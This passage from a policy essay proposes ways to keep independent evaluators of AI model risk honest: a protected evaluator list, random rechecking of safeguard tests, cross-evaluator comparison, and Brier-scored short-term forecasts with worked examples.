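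### Who controls the list

A fair lottery offers little protection if someone has filled the list with sympathetic evaluators, or if a minister can replace the board as Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee. India's 2025 rules carry a related risk because the central government can give auditors binding directions, and if an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's is final.

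A law could set the qualifications for the list and let evaluators appeal their removal in court. It could also fix the rate of the levy, so that nobody could quietly cut the budget after an unwelcome report. The board could hold its draws in public. A legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

### Checking evaluators without a catastrophe

Rechecking is harder to copy because nobody can remeasure the probability of a catastrophe. A separate team could still repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, such as those measuring how often forbidden requests get past a model's filters. This would catch tests the evaluator had skipped or run badly. It might also have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters sooner. But it would not settle disagreements about what the results mean.

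Comparing evaluators who assess the same models would help a little, since the board could pair an evaluator who consistently gave lower estimates than its partners with a stricter one. But honest estimates vary so much that finding such a pattern would take a long time. With the spread used in the earlier examples, ten shared assessments would reveal a consistent difference between two evaluators only if it was more than about sevenfold, and detecting a twofold difference would take about 85. The board should also avoid paying evaluators for agreeing with each other, since they would then try to guess each other's answers.

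Scoring evaluators on short-term predictions would give faster feedback. The board could ask them for the probability that outside testers will defeat a model's safeguards within 90 days. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the testers succeeded, an evaluator who said 10% would score 0.81, while one who said 60% would score 0.16.

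Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting what they believe. An evaluator who thinks the chance of an event is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, or 0.49 by reporting 10% to please the developer. The board could pay a bonus for low scores over a few dozen predictions, as the Gujarat trial did for accurate readings, and stop assigning work to evaluators who did badly.

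An evaluator could still forecast these events well and be wrong about catastrophes, which depend on rarer failures and on how people respond to them. An evaluator could also be honest on the scored questions and lenient on the final estimate, which nobody can score. The board could make such leniency harder by requiring evaluators to break the final estimate into steps, such as the chance that a safeguard fails and the chance that someone then exploits the failure. The board could score the steps that can be checked and publish the rest, so other experts could see which assumptions kept the estimate low.
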